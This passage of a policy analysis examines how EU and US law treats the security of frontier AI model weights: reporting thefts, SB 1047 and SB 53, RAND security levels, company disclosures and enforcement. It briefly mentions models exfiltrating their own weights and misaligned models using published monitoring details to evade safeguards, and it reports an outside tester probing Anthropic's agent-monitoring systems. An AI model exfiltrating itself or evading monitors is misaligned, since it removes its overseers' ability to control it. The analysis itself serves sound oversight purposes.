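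Under Measure 7.4, a signatory must also supply any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The signatory must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

The AI Office receives all this without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers may not withhold commercial secrets, but the Office must keep what it receives confidential, and the public sees much less. The national security exception could matter most for the best-defended models, because an American developer that reached SL5 with its government's help might be unable to describe part of its defences to a European regulator.

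The AI Office may also learn about security after launch. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the security details of Measure 7.3. The model could therefore be on sale for up to three weeks while the Office knows little about who could steal it.

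A developer does not have to submit a Model Report for a model that never goes on the market. Commitment 6 also applies during development, but for an in-house model the Office may have only the company's framework, which describes its measures at a high level.

### Reporting a stolen model

A signatory of the Code must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Code counts "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as one. The glossary's definition of that phrase covers unauthorised access as well as copying, whether by a person or by the model. In California, a developer that discovers a theft of its weights does not have to report it until somebody is hurt.

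The initial report covers the dates, the harm so far, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Since nobody can take back a copied file, Samwald and colleagues define "resolved" as the company having rectified the harm "if possible" and dealt with the remaining risks.

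Both the Act and the Code require reports of "serious incidents", but the Act's definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, does not mention weights. It covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own, so a lawyer could argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until it leads to one of these outcomes.

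The argument is probably wrong for signatories. If it were right, the five-day rule would add almost nothing, because most incidents that caused one of those harms would already have their own deadline. The company would also have trouble denying that the theft was at least a "near miss", which the Code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident. Near misses are among the listed grounds for updating the Model Report, so the AI Office should still learn of the theft, but later.

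A company that hasn't signed the Code has a stronger case for not reporting an incident, because the Act contains neither the five-day deadline nor the reference to weights. The company could still have to argue over whether losing control of an expensive model counts as "serious harm to property" when the original file is intact. The European Commission's draft guidance on incidents (2025) doesn't answer this, since it covers high-risk AI systems and excludes Article 55. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025), the Commission published a reporting template for Article 55 in November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list.

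### Who signed, and what binds the rest?

By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In April the Commission had listed 28 companies besides xAI. Eight of those, including Accexible and Lawise, are no longer listed, but none of the eight is a frontier developer.

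The number of signatories is a weak indicator of weight security, because the chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk, and signing this chapter is optional for everyone else. The notable absences are Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and NVIDIA. Both publish weights for some of their models, and Commitment 6 would not apply to those models after release.

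Article 55 still applies to companies that decline to sign the Code. It binds Meta as much as OpenAI if Meta has a model with systemic risk on the European market. A company outside the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The European Commission expects such companies to report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information. A company that refused to sign could therefore have to explain why it has no register of copies or no integrity tests. It would have more freedom over the Security Goal, because the Code's glossary, not the Act, sets the minimum range of attackers the goal must cover.

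Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, and a revised Code binds only those who sign it again. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years, and it already chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to ensure they apply the Code consistently. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered copyright, systemic risk management and the monitoring of models after release. The taskforce could also agree on what "as appropriate" means for confidential computing or outside reviews. Until it or the Commission does, each signatory proposes its own answer in a Model Report, and the AI Office must decide whether to accept it.

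## Why did lawmakers not set a security level?

Lawmakers considered stronger rules before settling on the current ones. California's legislature passed a bill requiring reasonable protection against sophisticated attackers, and drafts of the EU's Code of Practice named RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) for nearly seven months.

### The duty California's governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". These would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", which the bill defined as adversaries with sophisticated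 expertise and significant resources who can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception.

This duty was substantive, but it did not set a security level. The definition covers a standard operation by a leading state and might cover a well-funded gang. The word "reasonable" left open how often such an attacker had to fail. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the weights, the developer could have argued that no private company could reasonably be expected to stop the theft. RAND's view that nobody could yet achieve SL5 would have supported that argument.

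The bill's other provisions would have made more difference to a company like the imaginary Developer B, which promises only "industry-standard controls". The bill would have required each developer to write a safety protocol that stated its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to readily tell whether the developer had followed them. B's phrase would not have been specific enough. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the attorney general could have demanded the unredacted protocol. Developers would also have had to report a theft of weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, even if no harm had yet occurred.

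A forum post, *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, called the security clause's reference to advanced persistent threats the bill's "single biggest flaw". The post quoted a version without the word "reasonable", which appears in the bill the legislature passed. The objection was stronger against the quoted wording, which might have required a developer to stop every capable state.

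Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a year to the day before he signed SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by computing power and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

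Governor Newsom's 2024 veto message for SB 1047 did not mention weight security, and some of his objections apply to it better than others. Where a developer deploys a model has little bearing on the danger of theft, because the thief chooses where to run the stolen copy. He also objected to the bill's computing threshold, but SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same one and adds a revenue test for its main duties. His demand for evidence is harder to dismiss, because there was little public evidence of stolen weights in 2024 and there still is.

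Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, replied in a statement published by the California State Senate that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 later made such commitments enforceable by requiring companies to comply with their own frameworks, but it let them decide what to promise.

### The case for transparency first

After the veto, Newsom asked three scholars, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill, but it gave the fullest argument for starting with disclosure.

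The argument begins with the "evidence dilemma", a term Bommasani and colleagues borrowed from an international scientific report. If a government acts early on little evidence, its rules may turn out useless, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to act. To get around this, they suggested policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers and reports of harmful incidents. They listed "safety and security practices" among the areas where outsiders knew too little.

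Requiring disclosure before setting a security level makes sense for model weights. In 2025, legislators could not find out how many people at each developer were able to copy the weights. Without such facts, nobody outside the companies could say whether requiring SL3 would mean a few months of work or rebuilding the company. Disclosure could supply those facts, and a standard could follow.

But the group attached conditions. It wanted policymakers to develop clear standards for what companies publish, along with independent checks, under the motto "trust but verify". Two of its historical cases show why. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies misrepresented important data in public while their internal documents recorded climate risks. The group was careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. It also rejected the idea that only harm that has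 already happened counts as evidence, arguing that people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. By that reasoning, the small number of known thefts is a weak argument for waiting.

SB 53 adopted the disclosure requirement but dropped much of the verification. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The same analysis lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. That last change is probably why a theft of weights has to result in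 injury before anyone must report it.

The committee recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while three other business organizations opposed the bill unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. The group's report can explain why California began with disclosure, but not why the audits were dropped, since it had recommended independent checks. Lawmakers seem to have cut the audits to get the bill passed.

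### New York and Washington

New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a developer's protocol to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections, including against sophisticated actors. This kept the idea behind SB 1047's security clause but put it in a document that the company would write and follow. In March 2026, an amendment replaced this text with language modelled on California's. The change gave companies operating in both states a single template, but it removed the word "reasonable", which had given courts some standard for judging a protocol.

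The federal government approached the problem through export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies that wanted standing permission to run large data centres abroad had to meet security conditions. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind it, saying it burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries placed in a lower tier. Neither objection concerned weight security. Because the rule covered exports, it would not have set how well a developer had to protect weights on its own servers in the United States.

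### SL3 in the European drafts

The independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice came closest to mandating a level. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, committed signatories to security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". Its drafters said that people had asked them to be more concrete and that they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

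The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the security level but loosened the means of reaching it. Signatories would have had to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", with the detailed measures now serving as examples. In the notes to the draft, the drafters described this as an "outcome-based approach" and said they had adopted it because respondents found the earlier measures too prescriptive.

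The final Code of July 2025 doesn't include SL3 as a minimum.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | A goal the signatory writes, which must cover non-state attackers and insiders |
| Listed measures | Required | Examples | Required, unless the signatory uses an equivalent |
| If the signatory expects attacks by states | Encouraged to meet SL4 or above | Must meet at least SL4 | Must cover them in its goal, with no level named |
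| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | An example, "as necessary" | If internal expertise is inadequate, and as appropriate |

The drafters attached notes to the second and third drafts explaining their changes, but nobody seems to have published an explanation for removing SL3. They may have removed it because many companies risked being in breach on the day they signed. The third draft required a signatory to meet SL4 if it could "reasonably foresee" an attack at OC4, the grade of a leading state's standard operations. By RAND's estimate, states can mount these so often that a frontier developer would have struggled to call one unforeseeable. In practice, the draft may have required SL4 from the strongest companies when RAND's 2024 findings suggested that the industry as a whole had not reached SL3. This explanation is inferred from the texts, but the European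 Commission's later decision to give signatories extra time on security also suggests it.

The change can be seen in METR's example framework for developers to adapt. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* listed "at least RAND SL3" among its general requirements. The version revised after the final Code, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), generally requires only "robust" security. It lists SL3 beside a particular danger: a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR warns that its suggested safeguards may not be sufficient and that the Code doesn't prescribe them.

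The final Code still has a standard that changes over time and could partly substitute for SL3. Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories accept that appropriate measures "will often require" them to adopt at least the state of the art. By the Code's definition, which METR quotes, the state of the art "goes beyond best practice", so a signatory can't defend weak security just by showing that its rivals' security is equally weak. But nobody has settled what the state of the art in weight security is, and RAND's scale is one of the few candidates.

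### Is there a standard to mandate?

Opponents of a mandated level can quote RAND's warning that its benchmarks are not a complete standard. A company that could be fined for missing SL3 needs to know beforehand what would count as meeting it.

RAND's experts disagreed mainly about the highest security levels, which is a good reason not to write SL5 into law but no reason to leave out SL2. A legal minimum of SL2 would already forbid keeping the weights on employees' laptops. Waiting for a finished standard is also partly circular, because companies and auditors have little reason to agree on a test for SL3 until somebody requires one.

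A harder problem is whether the law should set a goal or list measures. An inspector can't observe whether a company has met the goal, and a company can follow the list and still be easy to steal from. The European drafters evidently found this difficult too, since they tried three combinations of goal and list in seven months. The final version sensibly keeps a list and lets companies substitute equivalent measures, but the drafters could also have kept SL3 as the goal.

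### Would a fixed level go out of date?

Newsom wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and the European drafters shared that concern. In a note on safeguards against misuse, they warned that a fixed set of measures might become outdated "or worse, actively counterproductive". A company might also treat the legal minimum as its target. Anthropic dropped detailed lists from its own policy because they became too rigid.

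The objection that security requirements become outdated is strong against a list of required measures, but much weaker against a level defined by the attacker. Suppose a law in 2025 had required developers to be able to stop ten experienced criminals with a budget of $1 million. If AI tools made those criminals twice as effective by 2027, the law would require better defences without being amended. Legislators would still have to review the number of criminals and the budget from time to time.

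Lawmakers could also tie the security level to what a model can do, so that a weak model doesn't need expensive protection. Google DeepMind's framework and METR's example already do this. The drawback is that someone must decide when a model has crossed the threshold, and under both documents the developer decides. A law could give an outside evaluator a say in that decision.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that early choices shape a technology for a long time. This is a reason to avoid a badly designed standard, but equally a reason to worry about having none, because a company that builds its data centres without shielding or isolation can't add them quickly later. Their examples of rules that helped both innovation and public trust were pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. These rules go beyond disclosure by setting requirements, as a building code does for fire escapes.

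### Who pays for security, and who for a theft?

Strong security costs money and slows research. A law that requires too much of it could push AI development outside the law's jurisdiction, or leave the market to the few companies that can afford to comply.

A developer that chooses its own security level will tend to buy too little security, because most of the harm from a theft may fall on other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that a security measure costing $100 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 6 per cent to 1 per cent. The measure would save the company an expected $50 million a year, which is half its price, but it would save the company and everyone else a combined $500 million. A company that feared for its reputation might put its own loss higher. But if its share of the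 harm is small enough, it can still reject a measure worth several times its price. A law that only requires developers to describe their security allows this, as long as the description is accurate.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends the $100 million falls behind rivals that don't. Anthropic recommends protections for the whole industry that it does not commit to alone. Its reason seems to support a rule that binds every company, although its support for SB 53 doesn't mean it supports requiring SL4 by law.

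A common rule helps only if it covers the relevant competitors. SB 1047 could not have applied to a developer with no connection to California, and no American or European law can stop a foreign company from publishing the weights of a similarly capable model. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for the few models that are clearly ahead of anything available elsewhere.

### Who would decide whether a company had reached it?

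To enforce SL3, a regulator would need people who can inspect a frontier developer's network and challenge its engineers' claims. Few people can do this, and the developers pay them well. Newsom feared that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security because it overlooked smaller models. A law that required SL3 without inspectors might also give the public a false sense of security.

Lawmakers chose some of this weakness. SB 1047 would have paired its duty with yearly audits at the developer's expense and a new Board of Frontier Models within state government, so the attorney general would not have had to inspect anything alone. SB 53 includes neither the audits nor the board. Weak regulators also make a disclosure law less effective, because someone has to notice when a developer's description is untrue.

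SB 1047 required a protocol to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to check. This rule avoids most of these objections because it needed no agreed scale and would not have frozen any particular practice. A company could have written "no more than 20 people can copy the weights" or "no more than 300", and an auditor could have checked either limit by counting. Newsom's message raised no objection to the rule, but California left it out of SB 53. New York's "in detail" wording restores part of it from January 2027.

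## What have developers published, and what may they withhold?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and lets each company decide how much to write about protecting its weights. Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

### Legal documents beside voluntary ones

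Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, separate from its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. According to its announcement, the framework includes a description of how the company protects model weights. The policy remains voluntary and sets out what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* web page puts both documents under one heading, although SB 53 makes only the framework binding.

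The split between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework affects which promises the law protects. Anthropic praised SB 53 in the announcement because companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments. Two months later it dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and published the change with its reasons. But that commitment was in the voluntary policy, and SB 53's 30-day rule on publishing changes covers only the compliance framework. Unless that framework contained the same promise, Anthropic was free to drop it without telling anyone.

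OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. The document serves as both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. Before then, OpenAI seems to have relied on its voluntary Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, although the source for this is a little-known blog, Controlplane Labs' *They Asked for Regulation*. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and noted that it includes practices beyond what the law requires. If the blog is right, those extra practices were legally binding in California for about five months but no longer are.

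Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, thought the frameworks of all five companies had "weak teeth" and found that they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear rules on who decides. Neither California nor the EU requires a separate document, so a company may also use its voluntary framework to comply.

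### What the documents reveal about weights

The table compares OpenAI's legal document with its voluntary one and with Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard as of May 2025, when Anthropic first applied it.

| | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (legal, 2026) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary, 2025) | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (voluntary, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker named | None | None | Hacktivists, criminal gangs and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company |
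| Level named | None | The company's own "High standard" | The company's own ASL-3 |
| Measures named | Encryption, multi-factor login, approval by several people, logging, rate limits, staff screening, sandboxes | Layered defences, restricted access, checks on suppliers | Access controls, threat modelling, continuous monitoring |
| Trigger | None for weight security | A High rating; at Critical, development halts until a standard exists | A model that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons |
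| Outside check | SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification | Independent audits | Audits, and simulated attacks by outside teams |

OpenAI's legal text is much more informative than the imaginary Developer B's phrase "industry-standard controls". It covers the weights under four headings that match groups in the EU Code's appendix: protecting the weights, hardening the interfaces to them, insider threats and security assurance. Some of the measures are demanding, such as approval by more than one person, which belongs to SL3 on RAND's scale, and running models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

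Readers can't tell from OpenAI's published security measures which attackers they would stop. OpenAI lists approval by several people as an example of its access controls but doesn't specify which actions need it. It limits interface access to "authorized personnel" and reviews that access regularly, but doesn't say how many people are authorised. It also calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive", so its actual protection may be stronger than the list suggests.

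The two certificates are outside checks of a company's general security practices. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certifies that a company manages information security systematically. Business customers routinely ask cloud companies for both. A company can pass without anyone having tried to steal its model weights, although OpenAI also lists simulated attacks among its checks.

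OpenAI's legal document falls furthest short of its voluntary one on what happens as models become more dangerous. Both grade models by capability, and at the legal document's top tier for hacking, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems without human help. In that document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and a risk-based allocation of resources, but not that a model at the top tier will get better weight protection than one at the bottom. The voluntary document, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, whatever the plans for release. The nearest equivalent in the legal document is that OpenAI may approve continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies a halt otherwise but doesn't commit OpenAI to one.

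It is also unclear which models the legal document covers. OpenAI applies its risk assessment and mitigation processes to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases" to internal ones. The security chapter refers to frontier models and unreleased weights in general, so the better reading is that it covers a finished model awaiting release. A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading that excludes such models, whose weights a rival would most want.

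OpenAI's legal document contains weaker promises than its voluntary one, but they are easier to enforce, because SB 53 lets the attorney general sue if OpenAI doesn't follow what it wrote. In the legal document, OpenAI also commits to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, which SB 53 already requires, and to present them to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

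The most informative passages on weight security are still in documents that companies published voluntarily. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published months before SB 53 became law, describes security aimed at non-state attackers. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) credited Anthropic with clearly defining which attackers were in and out of scope. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework names a RAND security level for each dangerous capability and explains each choice. If Google relies on that framework under SB 53, it is easier to sue than OpenAI, though it could argue in its defence that it was free to judge a lower level "adequate".

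### Redacting and leaving out

A developer may remove material from the documents that SB 53 makes it publish only if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must keep the unredacted version for five years. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a guide for companies, suggests that developers keep their published framework under version control, which would help in any later dispute over what it contained on a given day.

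The clause is reasonably strict. For example, a developer's framework might describe the software that monitors for copying of the weights and the volume of data that triggers an alarm. The developer could black out the volume, note that it had removed an alarm threshold because a thief could stay just below it, and file the full text. Readers would still know that an alarm existed. If the weights were later stolen, the attorney general could seek the original and check whether the threshold had been sensible.

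SB 53's redaction clause applies only to information that a developer has put in a document and then removed. The law doesn't require a framework to mention alarms, so a developer can leave them out from the start without noting the omission, giving a reason or keeping a copy. OpenAI's legal framework contains no redaction notice. Readers can tell from the word "non-exhaustive" that other measures exist, but not what kind they are or why OpenAI left them out. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" should make such omissions harder to defend and formal redactions more common.

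The clearest redactions so far are in a voluntary document, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Anthropic removed material to protect its intellectual property and to avoid informing attackers. SB 53's redaction clause doesn't apply to the Roadmap, but the company gave the sort of explanation the clause would require. It shares the full text with its board, all its full-time employees, and the trust that helps oversee the company.

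Employees are a large group to trust with a security secret. An intelligence service that recruited one of them could get the whole Roadmap, so the redactions mainly keep the full text from criminals, competitors and the public. The redactions probably still have some value, because most attackers don't have a spy on the staff. Sharing the full text with employees also helps accountability, since any of them can compare the company's private goals with its public ones.

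### The EU's public summaries

Measure 10.2 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safety and security measures. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or safer.

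The Code is looser than SB 53 here. A signatory can argue that publication isn't necessary, and it doesn't have to describe or justify what it removes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the AI Act requires little public transparency from model developers, which limits what a code based on it can demand.

Every signatory must have a Security Goal, but OpenAI's public summary, for example, names no attacker. The goals it gives are to protect weights and other assets from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise", which would apply equally to an amateur and to a foreign intelligence service. The Code probably allows this, since a summary can be short. Yet publishing the Security Goal would tell the public more than publishing most other parts of the Code's security commitment, and would help a thief less.

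Signatories report to the European AI Office in confidence, so a regulator there has usually seen the security details that they withhold from the public. California has no equivalent for weight security. Large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, but they don't have to send unredacted copies of their frameworks, so they may not have disclosed the withheld details to anyone.

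### Would disclosure help a thief?

Companies often object that describing their defences weakens them. Security engineers have long answered with a principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. By that principle, a developer can reveal that it encrypts its weights with 256-bit keys without weakening its defences, because a thief would still need the key.

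Unlike a good cipher, some defences weaken when their details are public. An alarm that sounds when someone copies more than 50 gigabytes in a day is much less useful once a thief knows the limit. Publishing network layouts, the names of people who can approve access, and especially flaws the company has found but not fixed would also help a thief. Ordinary readers would gain little from these details, since they couldn't judge whether 50 gigabytes was the right threshold. Regulators and auditors should see them because they could make that judgment.

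Some measures can be disclosed in general terms but not in detail, and companies already publish many of them. Anthropic, for example, has published its plan to plant fake weight files. An intruder who has read the plan still doesn't know which files are fake, and may take longer or give up. Disclosing which files are fake would defeat the purpose.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a similar division for models that developers use inside the company. Developers would publish high-level or redacted summaries and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. The paper suggests disclosing roughly how many employees have access to such models and how senior they are. It also warns that misaligned models, like human attackers, could use published details to evade safeguards. A model trained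 on descriptions of its own monitoring might be harder to monitor, which is another reason to publish a safeguard's goal and keep its settings private.

The hardest case is the security level, because publishing it could help thieves choose a target, even though it wouldn't tell them how to break in. Suppose a gang can make only one attempt, with a 40 per cent chance of stealing one company's weights and a 10 per cent chance of stealing another's. If the gang doesn't know which company is the easier target and picks at random, its chance of success is 25 per cent. If both companies publish their levels, the gang picks the easier one, and its chance rises to 40 per cent.

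These numbers are invented, but they show that secrecy can protect the weaker company. For disclosure to be worth the risk, publishing its level would have to embarrass the first company into improving until the gang's chance fell below the 25 per cent it had under secrecy. Publishing also does less harm if attackers can already tell which company is weaker, for instance by probing its network or talking to former staff. A capable state can probably do this, but a small gang might not be able to.

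A delay would help with this problem. A company could report its security level to a regulator at once but have six months to fix its weaknesses before publishing it. A company could also publish only a minimum, such as "at least SL3", without revealing how far it exceeds that. This would protect strong companies better than weak ones, since a company at SL2 would have to claim a lower minimum or say nothing, and readers might infer from its silence that its security is weak.

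Audit results need similar care. A company can publish who carried out the audit, what it covered and whether the company passed, without listing the flaws. In an example described by Charnock and colleagues, David Rein, of the testing organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. The public learned that an outsider had found weaknesses, which is informative even without a description of how to exploit them.

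The secrecy argument justifies withholding settings, layouts, names and unfixed flaws. It is a poor reason for not naming the attackers a company plans for, because Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have all done so. It does give companies some reason to delay publishing a low security level. Companies also have a motive to stretch the argument, since they can easily claim that an embarrassing fact, such as 300 people being able to copy the weights, would help an attacker.

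### How many companies disclose anything?

The best count of what companies disclose dates from shortly before SB 53 took effect. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. One question, new in the 2025 edition of their index and based partly on RAND's work, was whether the developer discloses how it protects the weights against theft or unauthorised release. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed this.

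That looked like progress compared with an earlier study, cited by Wan and colleagues, of 16 companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including on weight security. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing on their weight security commitment. The two studies covered different sets of companies, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to their own project, because some companies disclosed new information in response to it.

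They name only Anthropic and Google as having earned the point, but the other six can be worked out from the scores they report. The theft question is one of five on safeguards. They give each company's total for the five and, for three of the other four questions, which companies earned the point. Nobody earned the point for the remaining question. Subtracting the known points from each total shows that the eight are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney and xAI missed the point.

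Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had little to protect because they had already released the weights of the models in question. Of the eight companies that kept their flagship's weights closed, all but Midjourney and xAI disclosed something. xAI did not earn the point despite its strong promise to stop motivated non-state attackers, probably because the question was about measures, not promises.

A company could earn the point for disclosing its measures even if its security was poor or its description lacked detail, so a developer at SL1 could earn the same point as one at SL4. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers and got reports from seven. Microsoft and NVIDIA were among those that refused. The scorers compiled information on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public sources.

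Wan and colleagues use the result to answer the secrecy argument. They believe companies can disclose this much with "minimal, if any, loss to security". Their evidence is that Anthropic and Google, which cite security to justify withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the point. This is reasonable evidence that the companies see little danger in a general description, but it doesn't show that a more detailed one, with a level or a head count, would be equally harmless. Wan and colleagues also aren't entirely detached from the policy debate, since Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, helped write the EU's Code.

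Across all 100 questions, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the scorers changed many of the questions and made some stricter. Weight security was therefore one of the subjects on which companies scored better. Asking a specific question may have helped, since six of the eight companies that earned the point had written reports for the project, which required them to answer each question in turn. SB 53 requires developers to describe their "cybersecurity practices", which leaves them much more room to decide what to say.

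### Ro Khanna's letters

The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five American developers on 30 September 2026, asking about their defences and attempted thefts. His letters covered matters that no American law obliged the companies to reveal. Under SB 53, even a successful theft may not count as an incident if it causes no injury, and failed attempts don't count.

No company appears to have published a reply. Companies may have replied privately, and some would have good reason to. If a developer announced that it had detected three attempts by a foreign state, a fourth team that had got in would learn that it was still undetected. But an annual total without dates or methods would reveal much less, and it would be the first public figure of its kind. Developers could give officials the details in confidence.

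A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so the companies could ignore it. A congressional committee could ask the same questions and subpoena any company that refused to answer.

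## Who checks whether the descriptions are true?

California's attorney general can subpoena companies and take them to court, and the European Commission can demand information and impose fines itself. To see what those powers achieve, suppose a developer promises in its framework that no more than 20 employees can copy its unreleased weights, but the real number is 300.

### A false number in California

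SB 53 doesn't require anyone to count the accounts. State officials read the framework on the company's website, as the public does, and the company doesn't have to send them evidence that it is accurate. The false number would probably be discovered only if an employee reported it, a thief used one of the 280 extra accounts, or investigators found it while looking into something else.

One claim the attorney general could then make is that the company made a materially false statement about following its framework. The good-faith defence works only if the statement was also reasonable. Suppose the head of security counted 20 names on the official access list and didn't know that an old group of administrators had the same access. That would be an honest mistake, but a court could still find it unreasonable not to have checked.

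The other claim is that the company broke its own framework. In AGORA's copy of the law, the good-faith defence doesn't cover this claim, so an honest mistake could excuse a false statement but not a broken promise. If the framework had only described the situation ("about 20 people currently have access"), the state might be left with only the weaker false-statement claim, which gives lawyers one more reason to prefer descriptions to promises.

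An empty description is safer still. Developer B, which promises "industry-standard controls", can hardly be caught in a lie.

SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It does not specify how to count violations when the same false sentence stays online for a year. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty applies only to large developers.

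California therefore relies heavily on the employees SB 53 allows to report violations. The law forbids retaliation against them and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

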